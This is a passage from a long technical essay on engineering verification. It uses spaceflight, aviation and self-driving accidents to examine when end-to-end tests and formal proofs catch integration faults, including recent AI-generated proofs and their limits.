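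Boeing could have met this condition without a 25-hour run. Engineers could have saved every variable's value at the end of the first chunk and loaded those values into the second. Comparing the saved values with the assumed ones would also have revealed the 11-hour difference. Alternatively, they could have continued the joint test until Starliner first acted on its clock, which was due about 15 minutes after separation.

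Because of the clock error, engineers re-examined other software while the capsule was in orbit and found a second serious fault. Starliner discards its service module, the section with most of its engines, before it enters the atmosphere. The software would have fired the module's thrusters in the wrong pattern after separation, which might have pushed the module back into the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction before the landing.

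A test from launch to docking would have missed this fault, because the capsule discards the module on the way home. A list of first-time events through landing would have included that separation. The test would also have needed to simulate how the discarded module moved, since a check that the thrusters fired on command could have passed despite the fault.

NASA classed the Starliner flight as a "high visibility close call", and its review covered software errors and a loss of communications. Boeing set aside $410 million, mainly for a second uncrewed flight, which took place in May 2022.

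### Starliner in 2024: thrusters outside their qualified range

Starliner first carried astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, five of the service module's 28 small thrusters shut off. The capsule could not move forward to dock until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. NASA later brought Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

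NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. It named "qualification gaps" among the causes, along with hardware failures, poor leadership and a breakdown in working culture. Qualification testing shows that a design can withstand the conditions it will meet, with some margin.

*We failed them*, in The Space Review, quotes the investigation at length. Before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that thruster temperatures "could exceed qualification limits." NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". In contract terms, the thrusters depended on a maximum temperature that the rest of the spacecraft did not guarantee, and people on the project knew it. The investigation blamed inadequate systems engineering at Boeing, NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, and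 a programme culture in which people wanted two successful suppliers enough to accept extra risk.

The thrusters on Starliner's service module sit in housings called doghouses. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that a member of NASA's safety panel still listed overheating inside these housings as an obstacle to the next flight. A thruster can get hot from its own firing, from its neighbours and from heat trapped in the housing. Testing a single thruster in the open reproduces only the first of these.

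In Boeing's ground tests in July 2024, engineers put a new Starliner thruster through more than 1,000 pulses to imitate the flight from launch to docking, then through five simulated returns of 500 pulses each. According to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), they then added longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the temperatures in flight. This suggests that repeating the flight's sequence of pulses had not been enough to reproduce those temperatures.

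Unlike Hubble or Genesis, Starliner had already had something close to an end-to-end test. It had flown twice without a crew, and thrusters had failed both times. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of those flights often stopped before finding the direct cause, and either applied a fix or accepted the problem as unexplained. Perkin-Elmer's staff had likewise explained away two correct measurements. More realistic testing would not have helped either project much unless people were also willing to investigate unwelcome results.

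The investigation also found a flaw that even a complete trial mission would probably have missed. Starliner's propulsion system was supposed to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two faults, but it could not. The flaw had existed since early in the design, but nobody noticed it until shortly before the 2024 launch. A trial in which nothing fails cannot reveal a missing backup, so engineers have to find this kind of flaw by analysis or by causing faults deliberately.

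Establishing the cause of the thruster failures took more than two years. In February 2026 Aerospace America reported that the root cause was still unknown. The investigation's list of probable causes, which SpaceQ (2026) reproduced, included oxidiser partly vaporising, Teflon seals bulging inside the valves, and the firing pattern the guidance system required. By June, according to Spaceflight Now, NASA and Boeing had resolved 22 of the flight's 28 anomalies.

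Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, reported in October that the physical cause was settled. Heat had partly vaporised the oxidiser on its way to the thrusters. The seals had also swelled because a manufacturing and design defect left them poorly held in place, and the heat made the swelling worse. The software had shut the thrusters off because the pressure in their combustion chambers was outside its limits, but the thrusters themselves had not broken.

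Boeing has added thermal barriers, parts that carry heat away, and software that pulses the thrusters less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered thruster temperatures by about 100°F (56°C). The next flight, with cargo only, is due in January 2027. The redesigned valve part will not be ready by then, so the flight can test the cooling but not the complete repair. SpacePolicyOnline's *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (2026) gives the valves as the main reason for the long wait before astronauts fly again. ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026) reported that further upgrades and the certification of a new rocket will cost NASA another $359 million.

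### Judging a proposal to skip or split a test

Anyone who proposes to drop a test should first complete the sentence "Only this test can show that…" with something a person could observe. For the Genesis centrifuge test, the sentence would end with "the switches close when the capsule slows down." If nobody can complete the sentence, the test may well be unnecessary. Otherwise, the project needs another way to observe the same thing before dropping the test.

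The next question is whether the proposed substitute shares the error. Engineers can easily check this on paper by assuming the fault exists and working out what result the substitute would give. If the substitute would still pass, it provides no evidence about that fault, however carefully they run it.

| | What the missing test could show | What the project relied on | Result of the substitute with the fault present |
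|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | The telescope brings light to a focus | Measurements with the main null corrector | Pass, because the mirror and the instrument have matching errors |
| Genesis | The switches close as the capsule slows | A test that the switches open and close | Pass, because it ignores direction |
| Genesis | The same | Comparison with Stardust drawings | Depends on the person reading them |
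| Starliner 2019 | The capsule has the right time after leaving the rocket | Separate tests of each phase | Pass, if testers supply the right time |
| Starliner 2024 | The thrusters keep working at the temperatures of a real mission | Qualification at lower temperatures | Pass, because the fault appears only when hotter |

Finally, the choice of tests depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anybody could repair it. A fault that operators can correct in service justifies less testing than one they cannot. Astronauts could reach Hubble, and controllers could send new software to Starliner, but nobody could turn the Genesis switches around after launch.

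Rough arithmetic can combine these answers. Let p be the chance that the fault is present, m the chance that the substitute misses it, d the chance that the full test would find it, L the loss if it remains, and C the cost of the full test. On cost alone, the test is worth running if:

p × m × d × L > C

Suppose that the test costs $1 million and would find the fault 80% of the time, and that a failure would cost the $410 million that Boeing set aside. If the substitute shares the error, m is 1, and the test pays for itself if p is more than about 0.3%:

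1 ÷ (1 × 0.8 × 410) ≈ 0.003

If an independent substitute would miss the fault only one time in 20, p has to be more than about 6% to justify the end-to-end test. This threshold differs from the previous one by a factor of 20, even though the test's price and the possible loss are the same. Managers therefore need to ask whether the substitute is independent before they argue about price.

Nobody knows p accurately, so the formula is most useful for finding how small p must be to justify skipping the test. Anyone who wants to skip it in the first case should be able to defend the claim that the chance of such a fault is below 1 in 330. Where people could die, comparing costs is not enough to decide, and the team must show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level by other means.

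If the team decides to split a test, these rules reduce the danger:

1. Start each part from the recorded end of the part before it, not from ideal values.
2. Let the parts overlap, so that each continues until the next component has used what it received.
3. Put the real components on both sides of an interface together at least once.
4. Run at least one complete mission in simulation, including shutdown, disposal or landing.
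5. Reopen the decision if the design, the route or the substitute changes.

A test run in the wrong configuration also counts as skipped until it is repeated in the right one, as with the leg-unfolding test on Mars Polar Lander.

### When a full test is impossible, costly or unrepresentative

No laboratory can reproduce a capsule's entire return from deep space, with its speed, heat and changing air pressure. But the fault on Genesis depended only on the direction of the deceleration, which a centrifuge can reproduce. A test should keep the conditions on which a suspected fault depends and can be less realistic in other respects, as the Ariane 5 inquiry board argued about the simulated inertial units. White and Tilney similarly note that in simulators, an accurate interface sometimes matters more than an accurate copy of the whole component.

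This advice works best for faults that somebody already suspects. End-to-end tests are especially valuable because they can reveal faults that nobody suspects, and each simplification removes some of that value. A team that can't run one fully realistic test should therefore run several partial tests that are unrealistic in different ways, so that a fault that one test hides may appear in another.

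Cost is a stronger objection when the test comes late. By then, a fault is expensive to repair and the people in charge badly want the system to pass. White and Tilney write that when verification is a test's only goal, people tend to treat the flaws it reveals as "bumps in the road". Earlier partial tests help, and White and Tilney's guide allows realistic tests at any level, from a single unit to the complete system. The final test should then mostly confirm what the team already knows, but the schedule should still leave time to deal with unexpected results.

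A full test can also give misleading results. Gravity, test equipment and the limits of a test chamber change how a spacecraft behaves, and repeated trials wear out parts that have to fly. One successful run covers only one path through the software. If a fault appears in 1 run out of 100, a single end-to-end test will miss it 99% of the time.

This limitation would not have mattered for Hubble, Genesis or Starliner's clock, because one suitable test could have exposed each fault. Hubble's mirror was always the wrong shape, Genesis's switches always faced the wrong way, and Starliner's clock would have been wrong on any run that read the rocket's computer at the same early moment. Thousands of short tests on smaller parts of the system, or a proof that covers every case, are more useful for faults that depend on rare timing or unusual combinations of inputs.

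## Deciding what to verify formally: what proofs would have caught

Whether a formal proof would have prevented any of the four main accidents depends on which property engineers chose to prove and what they assumed about everything outside the software.

| Accident | Property to prove | Assumption somebody has to write down | Would the proof have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Every number fits the format the software converts it to | The highest horizontal velocity while alignment runs | Yes, if the figure comes from Ariane 5's own trajectory |
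| Mars Polar Lander | The engines stop only when the lander is on the ground | When a leg sensor can give a false signal | Yes, if the model allows false signals as the legs unfold |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The MCAS software does what its specification requires | The sensor is right, or pilots fully correct every activation | No, the proof would have succeeded |
| Uber test car | A change of label does not erase an object's movement | How often labels may change or be wrong | Partly: it would have exposed the lost movement but not the wrong labels |

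### Ariane 5: an alarm that only the trajectory could clear

A static analyser examines a program without running it and works out which values each variable could hold. For the software in Ariane 5's inertial unit, the analyser would have had to show that the horizontal bias always fits in 16 bits. A 64-bit floating-point number can be far too large for that, so without more information the analyser would have had to raise an alarm.

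Engineers can clear the alarm by protecting the conversion or by proving a range for the bias. Proving a range takes two short contracts:

```
Conversion of the horizontal bias
    Assumes:     -32,768 <= bias <= 32,767
    Guarantees:  the 16-bit result is the bias, rounded to a whole number

Inertial unit, while alignment runs
    Assumes:     horizontal velocity is never more than V
    Guarantees:  this conversion never raises an exception
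```

Suppose that the size of the bias is at most 400 times the horizontal velocity in metres per second (an invented figure, like the velocities below). The unit then keeps its guarantee if:

400 × V ≤ 32,767, so V ≤ 81.9 metres per second

If Ariane 4 reached 20 metres per second while alignment ran, the bias would peak at 8,000 and the proof would succeed. On a rocket that reached 100 metres per second, the bias could be 40,000 and the proof would fail.

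An analyser could calculate the limit of 81.9 without data on either rocket. But V depends on the trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. If someone had entered Ariane 4's value of 20 metres per second, the tool would have reported success, but the proof would have applied only to Ariane 4.

The programmers had already done much of this by hand, but they could resolve a concern with an argument that they did not record in the code. With a tool, an alarm stays open until somebody enters a range.

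After the accident, engineers ran a static analyser on Ariane 5's onboard software, as Lacan and colleagues described in 1998. The analyser sorted operations by whether they would certainly fail, might fail, could not fail or would never be reached, and it detected the error that destroyed Flight 501. This shows that the method can find such a fault, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would have acted on the alarm before the launch, when the project team thought the trajectory irrelevant.

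### Mars Polar Lander: what the model lets the sensor do

A model checker explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

The lander's touchdown logic is small enough to verify formally. Each of the three legs has four two-valued variables, and one more two-valued variable enables shutdown, so each phase of the descent has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. The model can allow any number of readings between the legs unfolding and the 40-metre mark, so it does not need to include all 6,300 or so.

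The result depends on what the modeller lets the sensor do:

| Possible sensor behaviour | Software as flown | Software with the missing line |
|---|---|---|
| Signals contact only on the ground | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| May also give a brief false signal as the legs unfold | Engines stop too early | Proved safe |
| May give a false signal at any time | Engines stop too early | Engines can still stop too early |

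The shortest failing sequence in the second row has two readings of contact, one of no contact, the check at 40 metres and one more reading. An engineer who saw it would ask what could make a sensor behave like that, and the leg test of June 1997 had shown a possible cause.

A modeller who did not know about that test might well have ruled out false signals and obtained the result in the first row. That proof would have been worse than no proof, because it would have certified a faulty program. It is safer to start with a sensor that can report anything at any time, and to rule out a behaviour only with evidence that it cannot happen. This approach also produces the failure in the last row, which adding the missing line does not fix. To rule out that failure, the team would need evidence that no false signal below 40 metres can last for two readings.

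The choice of property to verify matters as much as the choice of model. The specification required two consecutive contact readings before the software declared touchdown, and the software as flown met that requirement. Verification would have exposed the fault only if the property had come from the purpose of the whole system, which was to keep the engines running until the lander was on the ground.

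### Boeing 737 MAX: a proof that would have succeeded

In both crashes, MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading and moved the stabiliser as designed. Neither investigation attributed the dives to code that departed from its requirements. A proof that the software met its specification would therefore have succeeded, and it would have given Boeing another reason to leave the hazard rating unchanged. Proof might have helped with the AOA DISAGREE alert, which did not work on every aircraft as Boeing had intended.

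A more useful property to prove would be that the aircraft's stabiliser never gets so far out of trim that the elevator cannot hold the nose up. If the model lets the pilot remove any amount of each 2.5-degree activation, a model checker will find a case in which the pilot removes too little over repeated activations and the aircraft dives. The proof succeeds only if the modeller assumes that pilots remove all 2.5 degrees every time.

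Boeing had already accepted that assumption about the pilots. Only realistic trials with pilots could have shown that it was false, because writing it into a model would not have tested it. Engineers can still use a model to compare how much each design requires of the crew. The redesigned MCAS activates once per event and stops while the crew still has enough elevator control, so a proof about it could rest on much weaker assumptions about the pilots.

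### Uber: what can be specified and what cannot

Let x be an object's recorded positions, and let ℓ and ℓ′ be two different histories of labels for it. If P is the position that the software predicts for two seconds later, engineers can require that:

distance between P(x, ℓ) and P(x, ℓ′) ≤ d

When the positions are the same, different labels may change the prediction by at most d metres. Elaine Herzberg was walking at about 1.8 metres per second. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the software could have predicted that she would be 3.6 metres farther across the road in two seconds, but after a change of label it predicted that she would stand still. The old rules therefore fail this requirement if d is 1 metre.

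This property does not require a definition of a pedestrian, but someone has to choose d. The value of d cannot be zero, because a car and a person who have followed the same path for a second may well do different things next.

Proving that perception software labels every pedestrian correctly would require a formula that decides, from camera and lidar data, whether an object is a pedestrian. Nobody can write that formula, so developers train the software on examples. Instead of proving the labels correct, they can assume that any label may be wrong or may change at any moment, and then try to prove that prediction and planning still behave acceptably.

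### Would a contract have saved Ariane 5?

In 1997 Jézéquel and Meyer argued that the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 was a "reuse specification error". They rejected management, the programming language, the design and testing as the main cause. They proposed writing the limit on horizontal bias into the code as a precondition, a condition that must hold before a routine runs. They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the precondition. More importantly, the quality team would have gone through the preconditions one by one, and they argued that any competent team would have noticed that Ariane 5 violated this one. They accepted that the flight software would probably have run without the checks because computing capacity was limited.

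Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"*, replied from experience of flight-control software for fighter aircraft. Garlington listed five things that would all have had to go right:

1. The programmers write the precondition, and write it correctly.
2. The reviewers have the expertise to see the problem.
3. They read the code as well as the other documents.
4. They pick out this precondition from all the others.
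5. They have the Ariane 5 data to compare it with.

The fifth is the most damaging, because the unit's supplier did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory, so a test with automatic checks switched on would have used Ariane 4 data and passed.

The number of steps matters because all five must go right. Garlington gave no probabilities, but if each step had, say, an independent 80% chance, all five would go right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For better than even odds, each would need a chance of more than 87%.

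Garlington also found mistakes in the sample precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer had published. It takes a whole number, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number into a whole one, so the program would have failed before checking the condition. It also sets no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large for 16 bits. The sample was only an illustration in a two-page article, but Jézéquel and Meyer were experts who already knew about the fault when they wrote it.

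Even with a correct check, designers would still have had to decide what the unit should do when the check failed in flight. The software detected the overflow, and the specified response was to shut down. Garlington concluded that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, since a test of the integrated system would have exposed the fault without them.

Some of the argument was about how much the article had claimed. Jézéquel wrote that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed, and Meyer said it would be silly to call contracts the only method that could have found the flaw.

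*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) argues that calling the fault a software error was a mistake, because the range of the horizontal bias follows from the rocket's motion, which programmers do not control and cannot guess. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16-bit store, the rocket would still have been lost. Le Lann wrote that "flight 501 would have failed the way it did" even if the team had proved every module correct against its specification.

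Le Lann placed the faults in system engineering, at three points:

- In capturing the requirements, nobody listed the outside quantities on which the software depended or said when alignment should stop.
- In designing the system, the engineers assumed that a failed unit would simply go silent, whereas it sent diagnostic data.
- In sizing it, they gave the bias too little room and assumed that at most one inertial unit would fail.

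Le Lann proposed instead to prove the design of the whole system before anyone builds the parts. The designers would first solve the problem with quantities such as the maximum velocity left as unknowns, and the customer would then supply the values. Nobody could start programming until every value was filled in. Le Lann also argued that identical backups make sense only if engineers have proved that the design has no faults, and that otherwise the backups need different designs.

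Le Lann is right about where the main fault lay but unfair to the inquiry board, which did criticise omitting the trajectory and leaving the real units out of the system simulations. The claim that full proofs would make integration testing theoretically unnecessary goes too far, since a proof of the whole system would still depend on assumptions about sensors, hardware and weather. The best part of the proposal is its rule that work stops when a value is missing.

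That rule answers Garlington's fifth objection, and a static analyser partly answers the third and fourth, because it examines all the code and every condition. Jézéquel and Meyer were right to want the limit recorded where a machine can check it. But a precondition in the code would probably not have saved the flight on its own. The project also needed a rule against using the unit until someone had compared the limit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

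### Where the bugs are in verified software

Studies of verified programs support Le Lann's warning about proofs of individual modules. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for disagreements. They found more than 325 previously unreported bugs, including errors in every compiler they tested.

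Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose central stages have a machine-checked proof that they preserve the meaning of the program. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in those stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the equivalent parts. The wrong results from CompCert came from an early stage that the proof did not cover, and CompCert's developer later extended the proof.

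Another CompCert problem closely resembles Ariane 5's. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the processor omitted that limit on the assumption that the assembler, which runs next, would catch such values, and in this case it did.

Fonseca and colleagues found the same division when they studied three verified distributed systems. Of the 16 bugs, 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

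Together, the two studies are good evidence that proofs remove the kinds of bug they cover. They also suggest that testers of a verified component should concentrate on where it meets the rest of the system. Both studies examined research projects by leading specialists, so they provide little evidence about proofs that a company commissions in a hurry.

### What a proof costs now

The effort required used to keep most projects from using formal verification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, and that the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). That is roughly 435 lines of code per person-year and 23 lines of proof per line of code.

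Language models have changed this quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to manage the whole project. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

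The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover 239 entry points and assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

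The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of these bugs could make libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, write past the end of its memory.

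The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. A library that never crashes can still return wrong answers, so these figures do not mean that Claude did the equivalent of the seL4 work 123 times.

Other projects have proved more than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof to verify the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

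The security company Zellic has published a proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that working on compiled programs avoids having to assume that the compiler is correct, the kind of assumption that Yang and colleagues showed to be unsafe for ordinary compilers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects that the models of the processor and of Linux still have to be right, and that both models are large.

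### Whether cheaper proofs supply missing assumptions

Proofs can catch integration faults that end in a crash. A no-crash theorem of the kind Claude proved covers any input content, so it doesn't rely on assumptions about what the input will contain. If engineers asked an agent today to prove that Ariane 5's inertial unit never raises an exception, whatever its sensors measure, the proof would fail at the conversion of the horizontal bias. The engineers would then have to protect that conversion or find out what trajectory the rocket would fly. The same kind of theorem should have exposed CrowdStrike's missing 21st input and Cloudflare's limit of 200 features.

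In the other three main accidents, the software ran without crashing but did the wrong thing, so a proof that it would never crash could have succeeded for all of it.

For those accidents, somebody has to state the correct behavior, and language models can now write both that statement and the proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what such automatic proofs cover. They reproduced an existing system that writes short Python programs by way of Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those came with no guarantee about their output, and only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately written specification.

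Vempaty and colleagues stress that the system's instructions never required such a guarantee, and that a guarantee can be meaningful without referring to a separate document. The high acceptance rate was accurate but measured very little. They also tested their own system, which requires the reference. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed tests that it had not been given. They give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification allows any non-negative answer, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

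Models can also add assumptions without flagging them. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells formal verification, describe a test in which researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model wrote the step as a theorem about natural numbers. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem holds automatically. Component contracts have the same weakness, because a component meets its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false.

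The description of the program can be wrong too. When another group asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced something very close to the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little in common with the actual code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the program.

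Language models may also help find rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using them to look for logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, and found that the simplest ways worked best. That is promising for rules that a reader can infer from the code. The missing fact about Mars Polar Lander, however, was in a report on a mechanical test of its legs, and a model might have connected it with the touchdown code if someone had given it both. The fact that Boeing needed did not exist until someone timed ordinary crews facing a false sensor reading, so no model could have supplied it.

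Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with assumptions about the software and its inputs, and least with assumptions about people and the physical world. It also removes a safeguard. Keles points out that when a proof took years, other experts studied what it had proved and built on it. Experts cannot keep up if machines produce perhaps a thousand times as many proofs.

### Where proof effort pays

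The accidents and the studies suggest spending on proofs in roughly this order:

1. Failures that anyone would recognise, such as crashes, overflows and reads outside memory. These proofs are now cheap and need the fewest assumptions.
2. Connections between components. Showing that one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption may take only arithmetic, as with the pressure sensor that can report 402 kPa to a controller that expects no more than 250.
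3. Small pieces of logic that remember past events, such as touchdown detection, switching to a backup or restarting after an error. Testers rarely try every order of events, but a model checker can.
4. Complete behaviour of components that many systems will reuse. The cost is spread over all of them, provided that the assumptions travel with the component.

Keles compares software to a car. An engine has a simple, well-defined job, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. Some parts of a system are like the seat, including the labels a perception system assigns and a tired pilot's response. For these parts, money is better spent on trials than on proofs.

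### Reviewing the assumptions behind a proof

A reviewer does not need to follow the proof itself, because the checker has done that. These steps cover what the checker cannot judge:

1. Rewrite the claim in full. Keles wants people to stop writing "formally verified software" and to name the properties they proved and the thing they proved them about. The version and the assumptions belong in the same sentence.
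2. Find a person who can confirm each assumption. On Ariane 5, "horizontal velocity stays below 81.9 metres per second" would belong to whoever calculates the trajectory. An assumption that nobody will sign is an open fault.
3. Ask for one realistic example in which all the assumptions are true at once. The theorem about 3ˣ = 5 fails this test immediately.
4. Put a known fault into the program and run the proof again. If someone deletes the line that clears the lander's touchdown signal and the proof still succeeds, the model has ruled out the hazard.
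5. Run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a cheap way to find errors in a model, though it cannot show that the two always agree.
6. Test the real neighbours against the assumptions, particularly with partial, late, repeated and oversized inputs.
7. Decide what the component should do when an assumption turns out to be false. The proof says nothing about that case, so it needs a design and a test of its own.

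The fourth step is often the quickest way to find an empty proof. Someone who knows the hardware but not formal methods can suggest the fault, and the proof engineer can then rerun the check.

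## Evaluating learned driving software as a whole system

Developers cannot prove that perception software is correct, so they have to judge it by testing. Many tests score one stage of the driving software at a time, which can miss faults like those in the 2018 Uber crash. Driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo have since had other incidents in which one stage mishandled another's output.

### Why a learned stage is harder to integrate

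An engineer can find the limit of a hand-written routine, such as the 16-bit conversion on Ariane 5, by reading its code, but no line of code contains the limits of a stage trained on examples. In 2024 Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles because it could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In the case described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, the towed vehicle's rearmost axle was turned at a sharp angle, so the vehicle stayed at an angle to the one towing it instead of following directly behind. The implied interface assumption is that towed vehicles follow the vehicle in front, which few people would think to write down.

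Learned stages also tend to repeat a mistake many times in a row, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical. Suppose two detectors examine the road ten times a second and each misses pedestrians in 10% of images, so both score 90% when each image is scored separately. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that it misses the same person for a full second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The second detector's misses come in runs, so it detects nine people out of ten in every image and misses the tenth for the whole second. A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that time.

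A Cruise car made a persistent error of this kind in March 2023, when it hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid its front section from the car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and would pull the rear with it, even though the bus was slowing down, so the car braked too late. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks earlier.

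Changing one stage also changes the inputs of the next. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, the older features sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

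The new prediction method might well have shown an improvement if tested on its own, because the fault appeared only when an older feature acted on the predictions. The remedy is to reassess unchanged parts when they receive new inputs, as this feature did, or are put to a new use, as an old sensor was on the 737 MAX.

Waymo corrected the software in November 2025. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed, since most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

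### Why the score for one stage can mislead

Suppose two detectors each examine 1,000 objects. Of these, 100 are in the car's path, and the rest are outside it, such as parked cars and people on the far pavement.

| Objects found | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| In the car's path | 98 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Elsewhere | 882 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Total | 980 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 |

Detectors A and B both score 98%, but B misses one in five of the objects the car could hit, while A misses one in fifty. If B found 81 of those objects instead of 80, it would have the higher total score and still be far more dangerous.

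Counting only the objects in the path would solve this invented problem. On a real road, though, which objects matter depends on where the car is going and how others will move. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion and colleagues (2020) therefore let a planner decide. They give it the correct objects, then the detector's version, and measure how much its plan changes. If p(x) is the probability that the planner gives to position x when it has the correct objects, and q(x) is the probability when it has the detected ones, the difference at any moment is:

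D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

To see how this works, reduce the plan to two choices, braking and continuing. Say the planner gives braking a 90% probability when it knows about a pedestrian ahead, and 10% when the detector has missed that person. Then:

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.76

Missing a parked car behind the vehicle does not change the probabilities, so D is 0. Philion and colleagues found that non-experts agreed with their metric significantly more often than with existing metrics.

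This metric uses the planner to score detections, so the planner has to be sound. If it ignored jaywalkers, a detector that never saw them would lose no marks for missing them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a similar metric, warns that different planners can give the same detections different scores. It advises developers to verify the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner.

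### Why a good imitation of a driver may drive badly

Planning has a similar problem. The easiest way to score a planner is an open-loop test, which compares its plans with the path a human driver took in a recording. But Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction errors can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Choosing the recordings and error measure carefully significantly improved the match between offline scores and driving performance.

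*NuPlan* (2021) set out a benchmark with three tests:

- In the open-loop test, the planner tries to match a human driver.
- In the non-reactive closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car while other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. They cannot respond to the car, so some simply run into it.
- In the reactive closed-loop test, a planning model also controls the other vehicles.

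Two later papers used this benchmark. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues (2023) found that planners built from hand-written rules did well in closed-loop tests, whereas planners trained to imitate people did poorly. They also built a hybrid that improved the open-loop score without changing the car's manoeuvres, because the car follows only the start of each plan before making a new one, while an open-loop test scores the whole plan. They advise against using open-loop scores as the main measure of a planner, though all their experiments ran in one simulator.

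*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports the same split. Learned planners led the open-loop test, but a rule-based planner, IDM, scored highest in closed loop. However, a similar model controlled the simulated traffic, which may have given IDM an unfair advantage. When a planner and a simulator share a wrong assumption, the test can miss the error, just as the flawed instrument used to measure Hubble's mirror failed to reveal that the mirror was the wrong shape.

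Newer open-loop benchmarks score safety and progress instead of closeness to the human's path, and they predict closed-loop results much better. The correlation of 0.90 in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* came from one of these, NAVSIM. Among seven methods in the same paper, the one that stayed closest to the human's path had the second-worst driving score. The correlation between path error and driving score was too weak to rely on. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs of figures it publishes give about −0.14.

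NAVSIM combines five scores:

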